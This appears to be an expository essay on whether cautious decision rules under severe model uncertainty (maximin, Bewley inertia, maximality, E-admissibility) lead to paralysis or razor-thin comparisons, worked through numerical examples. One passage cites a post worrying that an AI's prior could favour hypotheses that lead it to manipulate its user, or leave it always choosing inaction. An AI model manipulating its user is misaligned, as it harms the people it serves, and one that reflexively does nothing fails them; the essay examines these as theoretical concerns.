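# Paralysis and epsilon-comparisons in decision rules under severe model uncertainty

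## The dilemma and the notions it uses

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its actions will lead to. Under the standard answer, expected utility theory, the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a number to how good each action's outcome would be in that case. It then picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of these numbers. But the agent may have no good grounds for the probabilities, for instance because several models of the world fit its evidence and disagree about what would happen next. Some economists, statisticians and philosophers think that such an agent should keep every model it cannot rule out, rather than pick one, and choose cautiously, considering how badly each action could turn out under any of them.

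Critics reply that this sort of caution defeats itself. If the agent takes enough models seriously, nearly every action goes badly on at least one of them. If doing nothing is the exception, the agent does nothing, however much it stood to gain by acting. If doing nothing goes badly too, the agent has to choose among options that look about equally terrible, based on tiny differences it has no good way to measure.

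In the dilemma, *paralysis* means that a decision rule recommends only inaction. People also use the word when a rule makes no recommendation, which is a different complaint. An *epsilon-comparison* is a choice that depends on a difference in value smaller than the agent's error in estimating it.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and sets of probabilities

The economist Frank Knight held that uncertainty is radically distinct from risk. Under risk, the agent knows the probabilities, while under *Knightian uncertainty* it has no grounds to assign precise ones. The paper *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes people who know that an action might produce any of five bad outcomes but know little or nothing about how probable each one is. Such uncertainty is called *severe model uncertainty* when it concerns which model of the world to use, or which *prior* (starting probability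 distribution) to put over the models.

Two urns hold only black and white balls. You know that exactly half the balls in one urn are black, but you don't know the proportion in the other. Daniel Ellsberg observed in 1961 that people tend to prefer betting on the known urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, shows why no single probability distribution can produce that pattern. If you would rather bet on black from the known urn, your probability for black from the unknown urn must be below one half, and the same reasoning applies to white. Both probabilities would then be below one half, although they must add up to 1.

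So either the people who bet this way are irrational, or rational belief need not take the form of one distribution. (There is a third reading, by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, on which people carry over a habit from ordinary life: when a stranger offers you a bet, you suspect that the stranger knows something. That would explain the betting without any new theory of belief.)

The case for dropping the single distribution doesn't rest only on urn examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of your degree of belief that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. You might say 0.75, but it's unclear why it shouldn't be 0.75001. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that precision is the wrong ideal even for an agent with unlimited computing power, because an agent that assigns a precise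 probability to every hypothesis doesn't give its evidence its due.

A *credal set* usually replaces the single distribution. This is Isaac Levi's term for the set of all probability distributions that the agent treats as open. The encyclopedia article compares it to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion and together make up the agent's state of belief.

With a single distribution p, an action a has an *expected utility*, which is the sum over all states s of the probability of s times the utility of a in s:

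EU(a, p) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

With a credal set, an action has a range of expected utilities, one for each distribution in the set. The action's *lower expectation* is the bottom of this range, which *Reasoning about Expectation* (2014) defines as the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of the expected values over the set. For the sets in this subject, the infimum is usually the minimum. *Maximin expected utility*, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced into economics in 1989, picks the action with the highest lower expectation.

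In the urn example, suppose your credal set puts the probability of black from the unknown urn anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet that pays 1 on black from that urn then has a lower expectation of 0.3, and so does the same bet on white, since the probability of white can also be as low as 0.3. Both bets on the known urn have a lower expectation of 0.5, so maximin yields Ellsberg's pattern. The worst cases for the two bets on the unknown urn come from different distributions, because black and white cannot both have probability 0.3. An agent that follows maximin therefore judges each action by the distribution that is worst for that action, rather than judging all actions by one pessimistic distribution.

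Maximin is one of several rules for credal sets. *Maximality* forbids an action only if a single alternative has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set, and *E-admissibility* permits an action only if it is best under at least one of them. Both rules can permit several actions, which raises other problems.

The *null action* is doing nothing, or keeping to the status quo. Some theories give it special status. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002) drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options and adds an "inertia assumption", under which the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers that alternative to the status quo. Such an agent therefore keeps to the status quo whenever it cannot compare the two. Maximin treats the null action like any other option and selects it only if its worst case is less bad than those of the alternatives.

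### A running example

An agent has a working model of its situation, which holds in state M and fails in state F. The agent can do nothing (N), go ahead with a project (A), or buy a small hedge (G), which earns a little in M and salvages almost nothing in F.

If the model holds, the project is worth 0.8, the hedge 0.55 and doing nothing (the null action) 0.5. If it fails, the project is worth 0 and the hedge 0.01. The value of the null action then depends on the kind of failure: it stays at 0.5 in the *protected case* and drops to 0 in the *exposed case*. For example, a saver who leaves her money in the bank is protected if her model of the stock market is wrong, but exposed if her model of the bank is wrong.

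The agent does not know how probable F is. It admits every probability from 0 up to some ceiling ε.

This makes its credal set an *epsilon-contamination set*, a standard construction in economics and statistics, which some authors also call the linear-vacuous mixture, as *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) notes. The recipe is to take the distribution of the working model, give it weight 1 − ε, and give the remaining weight ε to any distribution whatever. Here the working model puts all its probability on M. Let the arbitrary distribution put probability t on F, where t can be anything from 0 to 1. The mixture then gives F the probability

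(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × t = εt,

and as t runs from 0 to 1, this runs from 0 to ε. Those are exactly the probabilities that the agent admits.

The lower expectation follows in two steps. If F has probability x, an action worth m in M and f in F has expected utility (1 − x)m + xf, or equivalently m − x(m − f). None of the actions does better in F than in M, so m − f is never negative, and the expression never rises as x grows. Its minimum therefore lies at the largest x that the agent admits, which is ε:

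lower expectation = (1 − ε) × value in M + ε × value in F

In *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2002) derive the general version for any number of states, which is (1 − ε) times the expected utility under the working model plus ε times the utility in the worst state. They describe an agent who is (1 − ε) × 100% certain of her model but fears that, with probability ε, her conviction is completely wrong and she is perfectly ignorant. They also prove that an agent's preferences fit this formula if and only if those preferences satisfy a certain list of axioms.

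| Action | Value in M | Value in F | Lower expectation | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project (A) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8(1 − ε) | 0.72 |
| Hedge (G) | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.55(1 − ε) + 0.01ε | 0.496 |
| Nothing (N), protected | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing (N), exposed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5(1 − ε) | 0.45 |

At ε = 0 the set contains only the working model, and the formula is ordinary expected utility. At ε = 1 the working model has no weight, the agent admits every distribution, and only the value in F counts. The dilemma concerns the values in between. At ε = 0.1 the project is still well ahead, as it would be for an agent that trusted the model completely. The only change in the ranking is that the hedge now ranks just below the protected null action.

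In the example, the model can fail in only one way, and that failure is the worst state for every action that has anything to lose. This simplification matters later, because when there are many ways to fail, the worst one for the project may be quite different from the worst one for the hedge. Nishimura and Ozaki's formula allows for this because it takes the minimum separately for each action.

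### The argument in four premises

The argument below is a reconstruction of the dilemma. Its parts appear separately in critics' writings, but none of the critics uses this wording or order.

1. The agent cannot justify one prior, so it should keep a credal set as wide as its ignorance.
2. A set that wide contains, for every action except perhaps the null action, a model on which the action goes badly.
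3. If the null action is protected, a cautious rule selects it. If nothing is protected, the worst-case values of all the actions nearly tie, and small differences between them decide.
4. The agent cannot estimate those small differences reliably.

It follows that a cautious agent under severe model uncertainty ends either in paralysis or in epsilon-comparisons.

Premise 1 makes two claims, and the first has better support. Kaplan's argument supports the claim that the agent should keep *some* set. The claim that the set should be *as wide as the agent's ignorance* is much stronger, and a well-known objection to maximin, which Hill discusses, depends on it. You know nothing about the unknown urn, so let your credal set contain every probability of black from 0 to 1. The lower expectation of a bet on black is then 0, so under maximin you would rather bet on black from an urn that you know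 contains one black ball and ninety-nine white ones, which seems too cautious.

Hill replies that the set need not match the available information so exactly. A Bayesian's single distribution also goes beyond the information, which never singles it out, and nobody explains why agents with credal sets should be held to a stricter standard. If you use the range from 0.4 to 0.6 instead, the unknown urn is worth 0.4 to you and the urn with one black ball is worth 0.01, so you no longer have the absurd preference.

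This helps, but it leaves open what the narrower range means. You might have it because you believe that extreme mixtures are unlikely, or because you are willing to bear more uncertainty without believing that. Hill reports a theorem that makes the two hard to distinguish. Ann counts as more uncertainty averse than Bob if, whenever she weakly prefers an uncertain act to a sure amount, Bob does too. For two maximin agents with the same utilities, Ann is more uncertainty averse than Bob exactly when Bob's credal set is a subset of hers. So a difference in taste shows up as a difference in the set, and many economists conclude that the set reflects a mix of belief and attitude. On that reading, premise 1 is too quick, because ignorance alone does not determine how wide the set should be. But belief and taste can then no longer be cleanly separated, which is awkward where, say, climate scientists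 are supposed to supply the facts and the public the values.

A defender of premise 1 can argue that an agent who narrows its set without evidence makes the same kind of arbitrary choice that was supposed to be wrong with a single prior. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay against precise probabilities, grants part of this. According to the essay, beliefs are vaguer than any set with sharp edges, and whoever writes down such a set has to put the edges somewhere, but this is still less arbitrary than settling on one number. That seems right, but it means that a believer in credal sets already tolerates some arbitrariness about the boundary, so "as wide as its ignorance" describes an aim without giving a procedure for drawing the set.

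"Goes badly" in premise 2 is ambiguous. On the weaker reading, some distribution in the set gives positive probability to a state in which the action does badly. This seems almost trivially true, because an epsilon-contamination set mixes in any distribution, including one concentrated on the action's worst state. The argument needs the stronger reading, on which some distribution in the set gives the action a low *expected utility*. This holds only if the bad models can receive a lot of probability. At ε = 0.1, no distribution in the set gives the state in which the project is worth nothing a probability above one tenth, so the project's expected utility is never below 0.72. How much probability the bad models can receive depends on the size of the set, so premise 2 depends heavily on premise 1.

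The protected and exposed cases of the running example correspond to the two halves of premise 3. With ε at one half, the project's lower expectation is 0.4, so a maximin agent with a protected null action stays at home, which is worth 0.5. The exposed half also assumes that the worst outcomes are about equally bad, because otherwise the worst-case values would not nearly tie. In the example, the worst outcomes are worth 0, 0.01 and 0. If the project had kept a value of 0.3 in F, there would be no near-tie, and an exposed agent with a very wide set would have a clear reason to choose the project. The second horn therefore requires both that there is no safe option and that failures of the model ruin every option to roughly the same degree.

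Premise 4 concerns how accurately the agent can measure outcomes, so its truth doesn't depend on the decision rule. The hedge beats the project in state F by 0.01. If the agent's estimates of what happens when its model fails are off by 0.05 in either direction, a ranking based on that difference is little better than chance. The estimates are unlikely to be more accurate than that, since the agent would use the same model to make them. The premise matters only in the exposed case, because an agent with a comfortably protected null action can have a rough idea of how bad the alternatives are and still know which option has the best worst case.

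### Where critics have said something like this

The nearest published statements each contain part of the argument. In a 2024 discussion of imprecise probabilities on the forum LessWrong, one critic claimed that once you try to get real use out of a maximin rule, every action looks catastrophic and you can only pick the least bad. The qualification about real use matters because a narrow set of probabilities is harmless but changes little. An agent that has one behaves much like an ordinary expected utility maximiser, as the running example does at ε = 0.1, so it is hard to see what the set is for. A wide set does change the agent's choices, disastrously in the critic's view. The critic also claimed that maximality ends up permitting basically everything.

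This comes close to the exposed half of premise 3. But it does not mention estimation errors, and without premise 4, picking the least catastrophic option in a catastrophe sounds sensible. The critic acknowledged stating the claim without its supporting argument, and guessed that proponents of such rules would have some response. In the same discussion, a defender of imprecise beliefs objected that it gets things backwards to shape one's beliefs to fit intuitions about how much guidance they ought to give. If that is correct, an unwelcome conclusion counts against the decision rule rather than the first half of premise 1.

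Tamsin Leake states the other horn of the dilemma in *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, a post about which prior an AI system should use to model the person it is talking to. Leake worries that priors over computer programs, such as the Solomonoff prior, which favours shorter programs, may give too much weight to hypotheses whose predictions would lead the system to manipulate its user. As an alternative, she considers having Knightian uncertainty about the parts of the prior that nobody has settled, and then applying maximin, as in infra-Bayesianism (a theory of learning and decision for agents whose hypotheses leave part of the world unspecified). But then, she writes, there is no guarantee that the AI "gets anywhere at all". Its uncertainty might stay so large that it always picks the null action, because some of its hypotheses still imply that anything else is a bad idea.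 She adds that she might be greatly misunderstanding Knightian uncertainty.

One commenter thought that the remark misplaced the source of the uncertainty. The commenter said that the Knightian uncertainty in infra-Bayesianism comes from limits on which hypotheses an agent can find or write down, not from an adversary, and that the talk of adversaries is mostly there to make the proofs work. A reply in the thread said that this makes no difference, because whether you imagine an enemy who vetoes your actions or are merely being careful, there is probably some hypothesis that rules out any reasonable action. According to the reply, this problem is fundamental to maximin over Knightian hypotheses.

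The answer is right about the arithmetic, since a minimum over a set depends only on what is in the set, not on the agent's reasons for putting it there. But those reasons affect which hypotheses the agent includes. An agent that imagines an enemy has reason to include whichever hypothesis would hurt most, while an agent that is making up for gaps in its own list of hypotheses may have reason to include much less. The answer also assumes that any single hypothesis is enough to rule out an option. In the running example, this holds at ε = 1, where only the value in F counts and one bad state is enough to rule out the project. At any smaller ε, the bad state lowers the project's value, but whether it lowers it below the value of doing nothing depends on the numbers.

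## How maximin leads to doing nothing

Those numbers depend on how wide the agent's credal set is, and the theorem that supports maximin expected utility leaves the width open.

### The rule and its axioms

Besides the two urns, Ellsberg described a single urn with three colours, which makes it easier to see what a maximin agent gives up. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in unknown proportions. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* reports that most people prefer betting on red to betting on green, but prefer betting on green-or-blue to betting on red-or-blue. Some stick to these choices after doing the calculation and thinking it over. As with the two urns, no single distribution fits both choices. The first requires red to be more probable than green, and the second requires it to be less probable, because blue counts equally for both of the second pair of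 bets.

If your credal set contains every mix of green and blue, the lower expectation is 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on green. It is 2/3 for green-or-blue and 1/3 for red-or-blue. Under maximin, you therefore choose red over green, and green-or-blue over red-or-blue.

You give up a principle of independence, under which adding the same thing to two options should never reverse your ranking of them. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for blue added to each. The principle belongs to the axiomatic theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived an agent's probabilities and utilities together from its preferences. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, accordingly describe Ellsberg's choices as violating key axioms of rationality. But the prize for blue removes all uncertainty about the odds from the bet on green, because green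 and blue together make up exactly 60 balls, while it adds such uncertainty to the bet on red.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken independence to allow for this. They require the ranking of two acts to stay the same only when both are mixed with a constant act, which yields the same outcome in every state and so can't offset any uncertainty. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which means that if you are indifferent between two acts, letting a fair coin choose between them is at least as good as either. For example, a bet on green and a bet on blue each have a lower expectation of 0, but if a coin decides which you get, your chance of winning is one third whatever the urn contains. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci 2011) surveys this and other axiomatic alternatives to a single prior.

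The other axioms come from the standard theory. The agent can rank any two acts (Bewley drops this axiom), and its rankings are transitive. If one act does at least as well as another in every state, the agent ranks it at least as high. Its preferences don't jump when the odds in a mixture change slightly, and it isn't indifferent among all acts.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions such that ranking acts by their lowest expected utility over the set reproduces those preferences. The preferences determine the set uniquely.

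However, the theorem does little to determine how large the set should be, because a set with a single distribution satisfies every axiom, and so does the set of all distributions. It derives the set from preferences rather than evidence, so it doesn't support premise 1's requirement that the set be as wide as the agent's ignorance. There is also a practical reason to resist this requirement. *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* warns that if you allow for too many ways a model could be wrong, you may be able to say little of value about the decision.

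### The threshold for inaction

Maximin selects the null action when its lower expectation is higher than that of every alternative. In the protected case of the running example, the null action is worth 0.5 under every distribution. The hedge is worth 0.55 − 0.54ε, which drops below 0.5 once ε passes about 0.093. The project lasts longer, since

0.8(1 − ε) < 0.5 exactly when ε > 0.375.

Above 0.375, then, the agent does nothing.

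The same steps work for any action worth m if the model holds and f if it fails, compared with a null action worth s either way, where m is more than s and s more than f. The null action wins once ε exceeds

(m − s) / (m − f).

The numerator is the value the agent loses by staying at home if its model is right, and the denominator is the difference between the action's value under the model and its value in the worst case. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how bad failure is. If the failed project were worth −10 rather than 0, the threshold would be 0.3/10.8, or about 0.028, and an agent with three per cent doubt about its model would stay at home.

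An expected utility maximiser would also turn down the project, for the same reason, if it gave F a probability of more than 0.375. If two agents admit every probability of F up to ε, the one using maximin acts on ε, while one that averages evenly over the range acts on ε/2. The averaging agent therefore goes ahead with the project until ε reaches 0.75. When ε is between 0.375 and 0.75, only the maximin agent does nothing. Above 0.75 both do nothing, so it would be odd to blame maximin in particular.

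### Refusing two bets and accepting the pair

In the running example, at least one probability of F would justify staying at home. But maximin can recommend doing nothing even when no single probability would justify it. Nate Soares, a researcher on artificial intelligence, wrote a series of posts in 2014 about a friend who claimed to follow maximin, including *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule*. ("MMEU" is Soares's abbreviation for maximising minimum expected utility.) The friend knows only that the probability that a coin came up heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone offers him two bets. Each costs 50¢, and one pays $1.10 on heads, the other $1.10 on tails. If we count money as utility, the expected gains are as follows.

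| Choice | If heads has probability 0.4 | If heads has probability 0.6 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | −6¢ | +16¢ | −6¢ |
| Bet on tails | +16¢ | −6¢ | −6¢ |
| Both bets | +10¢ | +10¢ | +10¢ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The friend refuses each bet by itself but accepts the two together. No single probability of heads explains both refusals, because either heads or tails must have a probability of at least one half, and a bet on that side gains at least 5¢ on average.

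Soares asked his friend why he wasn't rich. The friend replied that he takes both bets together, which earns him 10¢ for certain, and that he does better than Soares in the worst case. Soares pointed out that opportunities often pass, so the first bet may be gone by the time the second arrives.

If the friend expects to be offered the second bet, he can treat the two bets as one plan. Let q be the known chance that someone offers him the bet on tails after he takes the bet on heads. In his worst case, where heads has probability 0.4, the plan is worth −6¢ + 16q¢, which is positive when q is above 0.375. So whether he does nothing depends partly on how much of the future he considers at once. A maximin agent that judges each gamble separately can turn down a long series of gambles that it would accept as a package.

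One commenter on the first post in the series described a stranger consequence, which is that the friend can prefer to avoid free information. Suppose the bookie will offer only one of the bets and will toss a fair coin to decide which. If the friend has to answer before the toss, he expects to gain 5¢ whatever the probability of heads on the mysterious coin, so he accepts. If he sees the result of the toss first, he refuses whichever bet he is offered, so he would rather not see it.

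Another commenter blamed the way the agent updates, since an agent that chose a plan before the toss and kept to it would have no reason to avoid looking. Such an agent can still be averse to ambiguity, because it would refuse the bet on heads if it knew from the start that no other bet would ever be available. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* answers a similar objection from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think that turning down free information discredits theories of this kind. He argues that the strange results come from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. This seems a fair description, but keeping to the plan has a drawback, because the agent has to accept a bet that it would refuse if it applied its rule after the toss.

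### Soares's case against the rule

In one argument against maximin, Soares asks what an ordinary expected utility maximiser would have to believe or want to behave like his friend. It could believe that nature sees which bet it has chosen and then always picks the worst coin weighting for that bet. Or it could believe that every weighting is real in some part of the world and care only about the part where its chosen bet has the worst odds. Soares finds the belief about nature paranoid and the preference bizarre, and concludes that a rule recommending the same behaviour is no better.

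A defender of maximin doesn't have to accept this translation of choices into beliefs, just as a person who locks the door doesn't have to believe that a burglar is outside. The translation still puts pressure on the defender to say what else could justify the choices.

Soares also argues that maximin doesn't even make an agent cautious. In his Game of Drawers, you face one of two boxes without knowing which, and have to choose drawer A or drawer B. In the first box, A gives a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of gaining $99,300, an average gain of $3, while B gives you $2. In the second box, A has an average gain of $5, and B gives you $10. The lowest expected gain is therefore $3 for A and $2 for B. An agent that applies maximin only to its uncertainty about the box opens A, and 99 times out of 100 it loses $1,000.

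The example shows that maximin protects an agent only from bad distributions, not from bad outcomes. Within a distribution, the agent is as willing to gamble as an expected utility maximiser. But the example is not an objection to maximin itself, because it counts dollars as utility. Soares himself says that aversion to ruinous losses belongs in the utility function. With a utility function that gives a loss of $1,000 its proper weight, a maximin agent would open drawer B.

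He makes that point with a larger version of the coin bets. If each bet cost $1,000,000 and paid $2,000,001, he would refuse either one alone but accept both together, which guarantees a gain of $1. An expected utility maximiser can choose this way, and he would, because losing a million dollars would hurt him more than winning a million would help. So refusing each bet but accepting the pair doesn't have to be a sign of maximin. Such risk aversion explains much of the caution people show in real life, but not Ellsberg's choices. Every bet on the urn either wins the prize or doesn't, and no change in how much you value the prize makes red both more and less probable than green.

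Soares's most extreme example is a tennis match that is already over. You have a logical sentence that is true exactly if Anabel won, but you haven't worked out whether it is true. You might say that your probability that she won should be either 0 or 1, though you don't know which. If you put both numbers in your credal set and follow maximin, Soares says, you will refuse odds of a billion to one on either player, because each bet loses for certain under one of the distributions.

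A defender can reply that you could toss a fair coin and back Anabel on heads and her opponent on tails. Your chance of winning is then one half whoever won the match, so at odds of two to one you expect to gain half your stake. (As with the bookie's toss, you have to keep to the plan once the coin has landed.) The defender can also reply that 0 and 1 are the probabilities you would have *after* working out the sentence, not the ones your evidence supports now, and that maximin doesn't require you to put them in the set. This second reply seems better to me than the first alone, but it again makes maximin's recommendation depend on how the agent chooses its set.

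These examples reflect a complaint about how maximin divides up an agent's uncertainty. The agent assumes the worst about one part and accepts gambles on the rest, and Soares thinks the line between the two is arbitrary. A commenter on his first post used the coin to make this point, asking why the friend should assume the worst about the coin's weighting but not about which side it landed on, when he knows neither. If he assumed the worst about both, he would never accept any risk of loss, however small. Defenders can answer that the friend has different evidence about the two, since he knows limits on how often such a coin lands heads but has no evidence favouring any weighting within those limits. That explains why there is a line, but in messier cases the agent may still not know where to draw it.

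### Programs that end in catastrophe

Another commenter on the same post suggested a principled way to separate ordinary uncertainty from Knightian uncertainty. The agent's ordinary uncertainty would come from a Solomonoff prior, and its Knightian uncertainty would come from its limited ability to compute what that prior implies. An agent that can run each program for only a limited time gets only unfinished histories of the world. The commenter proposed valuing these by discounting the future and assuming the worst about whatever the program had not yet produced.

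A reply in the thread objected that for every unfinished history, some program continues it into a hellscape. Such a program is very complex, so a Solomonoff prior gives it hardly any weight. But an agent that assumes the worst about the continuation ignores that weight, and the improbable program settles the value of the history. A further comment gave the proposal a precise form, in which an unfinished history x is worth

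U(x) = inf U(xy), taken over all infinite continuations y.

The commenter then conceded that the definition was optional and not very attractive, because a universe that simply ends seems better than one that turns into hell.

The objection is right about this definition, but it doesn't show that the agent does nothing. A hellscape can also follow inaction, and if the worst continuation is equally bad after every choice, maximin ranks the choices equally. Maximin leads to inaction only if the agent thinks the catastrophic programs produce worse outcomes after action than after inaction. An epsilon-contamination set also limits the weight given to such programs, as it does for any failure of the model.

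### Ignoring the evidence

Soares objects that a maximin agent has to act defensively forever, however favorable its environment turns out to be. In the 1950s, Savage similarly objected that minimax, the same rule stated in terms of losses, can make an agent act as if it knew nothing, no matter how much relevant evidence it gathers.

The running example shows when this happens. Suppose that the null action is protected and that the agent can run a test before it chooses. The test gives the right answer nine times out of ten, whether the model holds or fails. The agent considers going ahead with the project if the test favours the model and doing nothing otherwise. This plan is worth

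0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 if the model holds, and
0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45 if it fails.

At ε = 1 only the second number counts. It is less than 0.5, so the agent ignores the test and stays at home. A test with 99% accuracy raises the number only to 0.495, and it stays below 0.5 for any test that can wrongly favour the model, so Savage's complaint is literally true in this case.

The complaint that maximin leads to doing nothing depends on the set containing a distribution under which failure is certain. At ε = 0.5, the plan with the 90% accurate test is worth 0.61, so the agent uses the test, whereas without it the agent would do nothing. The plan beats doing nothing as long as ε is below about 0.84, and this limit approaches 1 as the test becomes more accurate. The complaint also requires that doing nothing guarantee at least as much as the agent could get from any action in the state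 the agent fears. Otherwise, the agent could gain by acting.

These calculations assume that the test still works when the model fails. If the agent doubts that too, its set includes distributions on which the model fails and the test favours it anyway. Let the set contain every such distribution with weight ε = 0.375, and suppose the agent updates each one by Bayes' rule. After a favourable result, the highest probability of failure that it admits is

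0.375 / (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.9) = 0.4.

The favourable result has made the agent more worried, and a second one brings the figure to about 0.43. So the complaint can hold well below ε = 1 if whatever ruins the model may also ruin the evidence. This is a danger under severe model uncertainty because people often use the model itself to interpret their tests. An agent who keeps maximin can avoid the problem by trusting some evidence independently of the model. Savage preferred to minimise the largest regret, which removes the problem in the simple version of the example.

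### Precaution and inaction

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, had earlier made an argument that resembles the first horn of the dilemma but differs from it. Strong versions of the precautionary principle require regulators to block anything that might cause serious harm. Sunstein argued that such a principle forbids inaction as well as action, because both can cause serious harm. Genetically modified food may have unknown dangers, for example, but banning it may deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. During a pandemic, a government that waits for better data may let many people die.

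A ban on risk can leave a regulator with no permitted option, because it tests each option against a fixed standard. Maximin compares the options with one another, so it always permits at least one from a finite list. Suppose a regulator in the running example forbids any option that could end with a value below 0.1. In the protected case, only the null action passes, and a very cautious maximin agent would choose it too. In the exposed case, nothing passes, but the maximin agent still picks whichever option has the best lower expectation. Sunstein's argument therefore shows that a ban on risk can be impossible to obey, but not that maximin leads to inaction.

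Defenders of maximin usually recommend it only under certain conditions. The philosopher John Rawls named three: the agent has no reliable probabilities, it cares little about gains above what maximin guarantees, and the alternatives could have outcomes it can hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner builds a precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the second option seems the sensible one.

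Sunstein objects that cases like this are close to trivial, because the agent gives up so little by choosing the safe option. Real precautions can be very expensive. A society that faces a thousand possibly catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities could spend everything on a few of them and have nothing left for dangers it knows are 90% likely. But he rejects the common charge that maximin presupposes infinite risk aversion. Critics who make this charge assume that the agent has probabilities and disregards them, but under full Knightian uncertainty it has none. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much the agent gives up to avoid it. He thinks regulators can often answer both questions without probabilities. Where catastrophe is possible and waiting is imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable.

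By these standards, the protected agent in the running example has only a weak case for staying at home. If its model is right, staying at home gives up a gain of 0.3, which is not negligible. If the project fails, the agent is left with 0, which may or may not be a disaster. The case would be much stronger if failure were worth −10.

Gardiner adds that only credible threats should count, which would exclude the programs that turn any history into a hellscape. But as Sunstein notes, an agent that can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability after all.

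## When a rule cannot rank the options

Maximin can rank any two actions because it reduces each to a single number, its lower expectation. Bewley's theory, maximality and E-admissibility instead compare actions under one distribution at a time. If one action is better under some distributions and worse under others, these rules may leave the agent without a ranking.

### Unanimity and inertia

Bewley's agent prefers one action to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the credal set. In the protected case of the running example, the project is better than doing nothing when the probability x that the model fails is below 0.375, and worse when x is above it. If ε is 0.3, the project is better under every distribution, so the agent prefers it. If ε is 0.5, the project is better under some distributions and worse under others, so the agent prefers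 neither option. The agent isn't indifferent, because adding a penny to the project's payoff would make an indifferent agent prefer the project, but this agent would still have no preference.

Unanimity recommends doing nothing here only if we add inertia, the assumption that the agent keeps the status quo unless it prefers another option. With inertia, the agent does nothing once ε exceeds 0.375, which is also the threshold under maximin. The thresholds match because doing nothing is worth 0.5 in both states, so the project is better under every distribution exactly when its lower expectation is above 0.5.

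An agent that follows inertia and a maximin agent can act differently if the project is already under way. The project is then the status quo, and the inertial agent stops it only if stopping is better under every member of its credal set. This never happens, because the set always includes x = 0, where the project is worth more than stopping. The inertial agent therefore carries on even at ε = 1, whereas a maximin agent would stop once ε passed 0.375. So inertia leads to paralysis, in the sense of keeping to the status quo, but it isn't a form of caution, since it keeps risky projects going as well as safe ones.

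*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a paper published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, applies Bewley's theory to interest rates. The central bank's beliefs give it a range of acceptable rates, and it leaves the current rate alone as long as it falls within that range. More uncertainty widens the range, so changes become rarer. If the current rate falls outside the range, the bank has to move it, but Bewley's theory doesn't say where to. (The paper tries the midpoint of the range.)

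Critics say maximin leads to inaction, but in several studies that the paper reviews, it made central banks more active. In the worst case, policy may have very little effect on output and inflation, so a bank that prepares for this case has to change interest rates more than it otherwise would.

### Permission without a recommendation

Maximality keeps Bewley's unanimous preferences but drops his inertia assumption. Levi's E-admissibility is stricter. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, an action can satisfy maximality by beating each rival under a different distribution, but it satisfies E-admissibility only if it beats all of them under the same one.

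In the protected case, both rules permit only the project when ε is below 0.375. Above 0.375, the project is best under some distributions and doing nothing is best under others, so both rules permit both actions. This is paralysis only in the second sense, that the rule recommends neither action.

The hedge separates the two rules. It beats the project when

0.55 − 0.54x > 0.8 − 0.8x, which means x > 0.25/0.26 ≈ 0.9615,

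and it beats doing nothing when

0.55 − 0.54x > 0.5, which means x < 0.05/0.54 ≈ 0.0926.

When ε exceeds about 0.9615, neither alternative beats the hedge under every distribution, so maximality permits the hedge. But no x satisfies both conditions, so the hedge is not the best of the three under any distribution, and E-admissibility still forbids it.

| Value of ε | Maximin | Bewley with inertia, starting from N | Maximality | E-admissibility |
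|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | A | A | A | A |
| 0.375 to 0.9615 | N | N | A or N | A or N |
| Above 0.9615 | N | N | A, G or N | A or N |

The agent seems to gain nothing from being allowed to buy the hedge. Suppose it tosses a fair coin, goes ahead with the project on heads, and does nothing on tails. This is worth 0.65 on average if the model holds and 0.25 if it fails, while the hedge is worth 0.55 and 0.01. So if the agent can toss coins, maximality forbids the hedge too. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, shows that the two rules always agree if the agent can randomise or has only two options.

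Whether maximality permits the hedge also depends on a tiny difference. If the hedge were worth 0 rather than 0.01 when the model fails, the project would be at least as good in both states, and maximality would forbid the hedge for every ε below 1. So even a rule that requires unanimity can make permissibility depend on an amount smaller than the agent's error. In the exposed case, though, neither rule permits doing nothing at any ε, because the hedge is better in both states.

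Troffaes gives an example in which maximin picks an action that is never best. The agent has six options and knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7. Maximality permits four of the options. E-admissibility permits only three of those four, excluding the one maximin selects, which yields 2.35 however the coin lands. But the agent could expect 2.4 however the coin lands by choosing at random between two of the other options, with chances of 20% and 80%.

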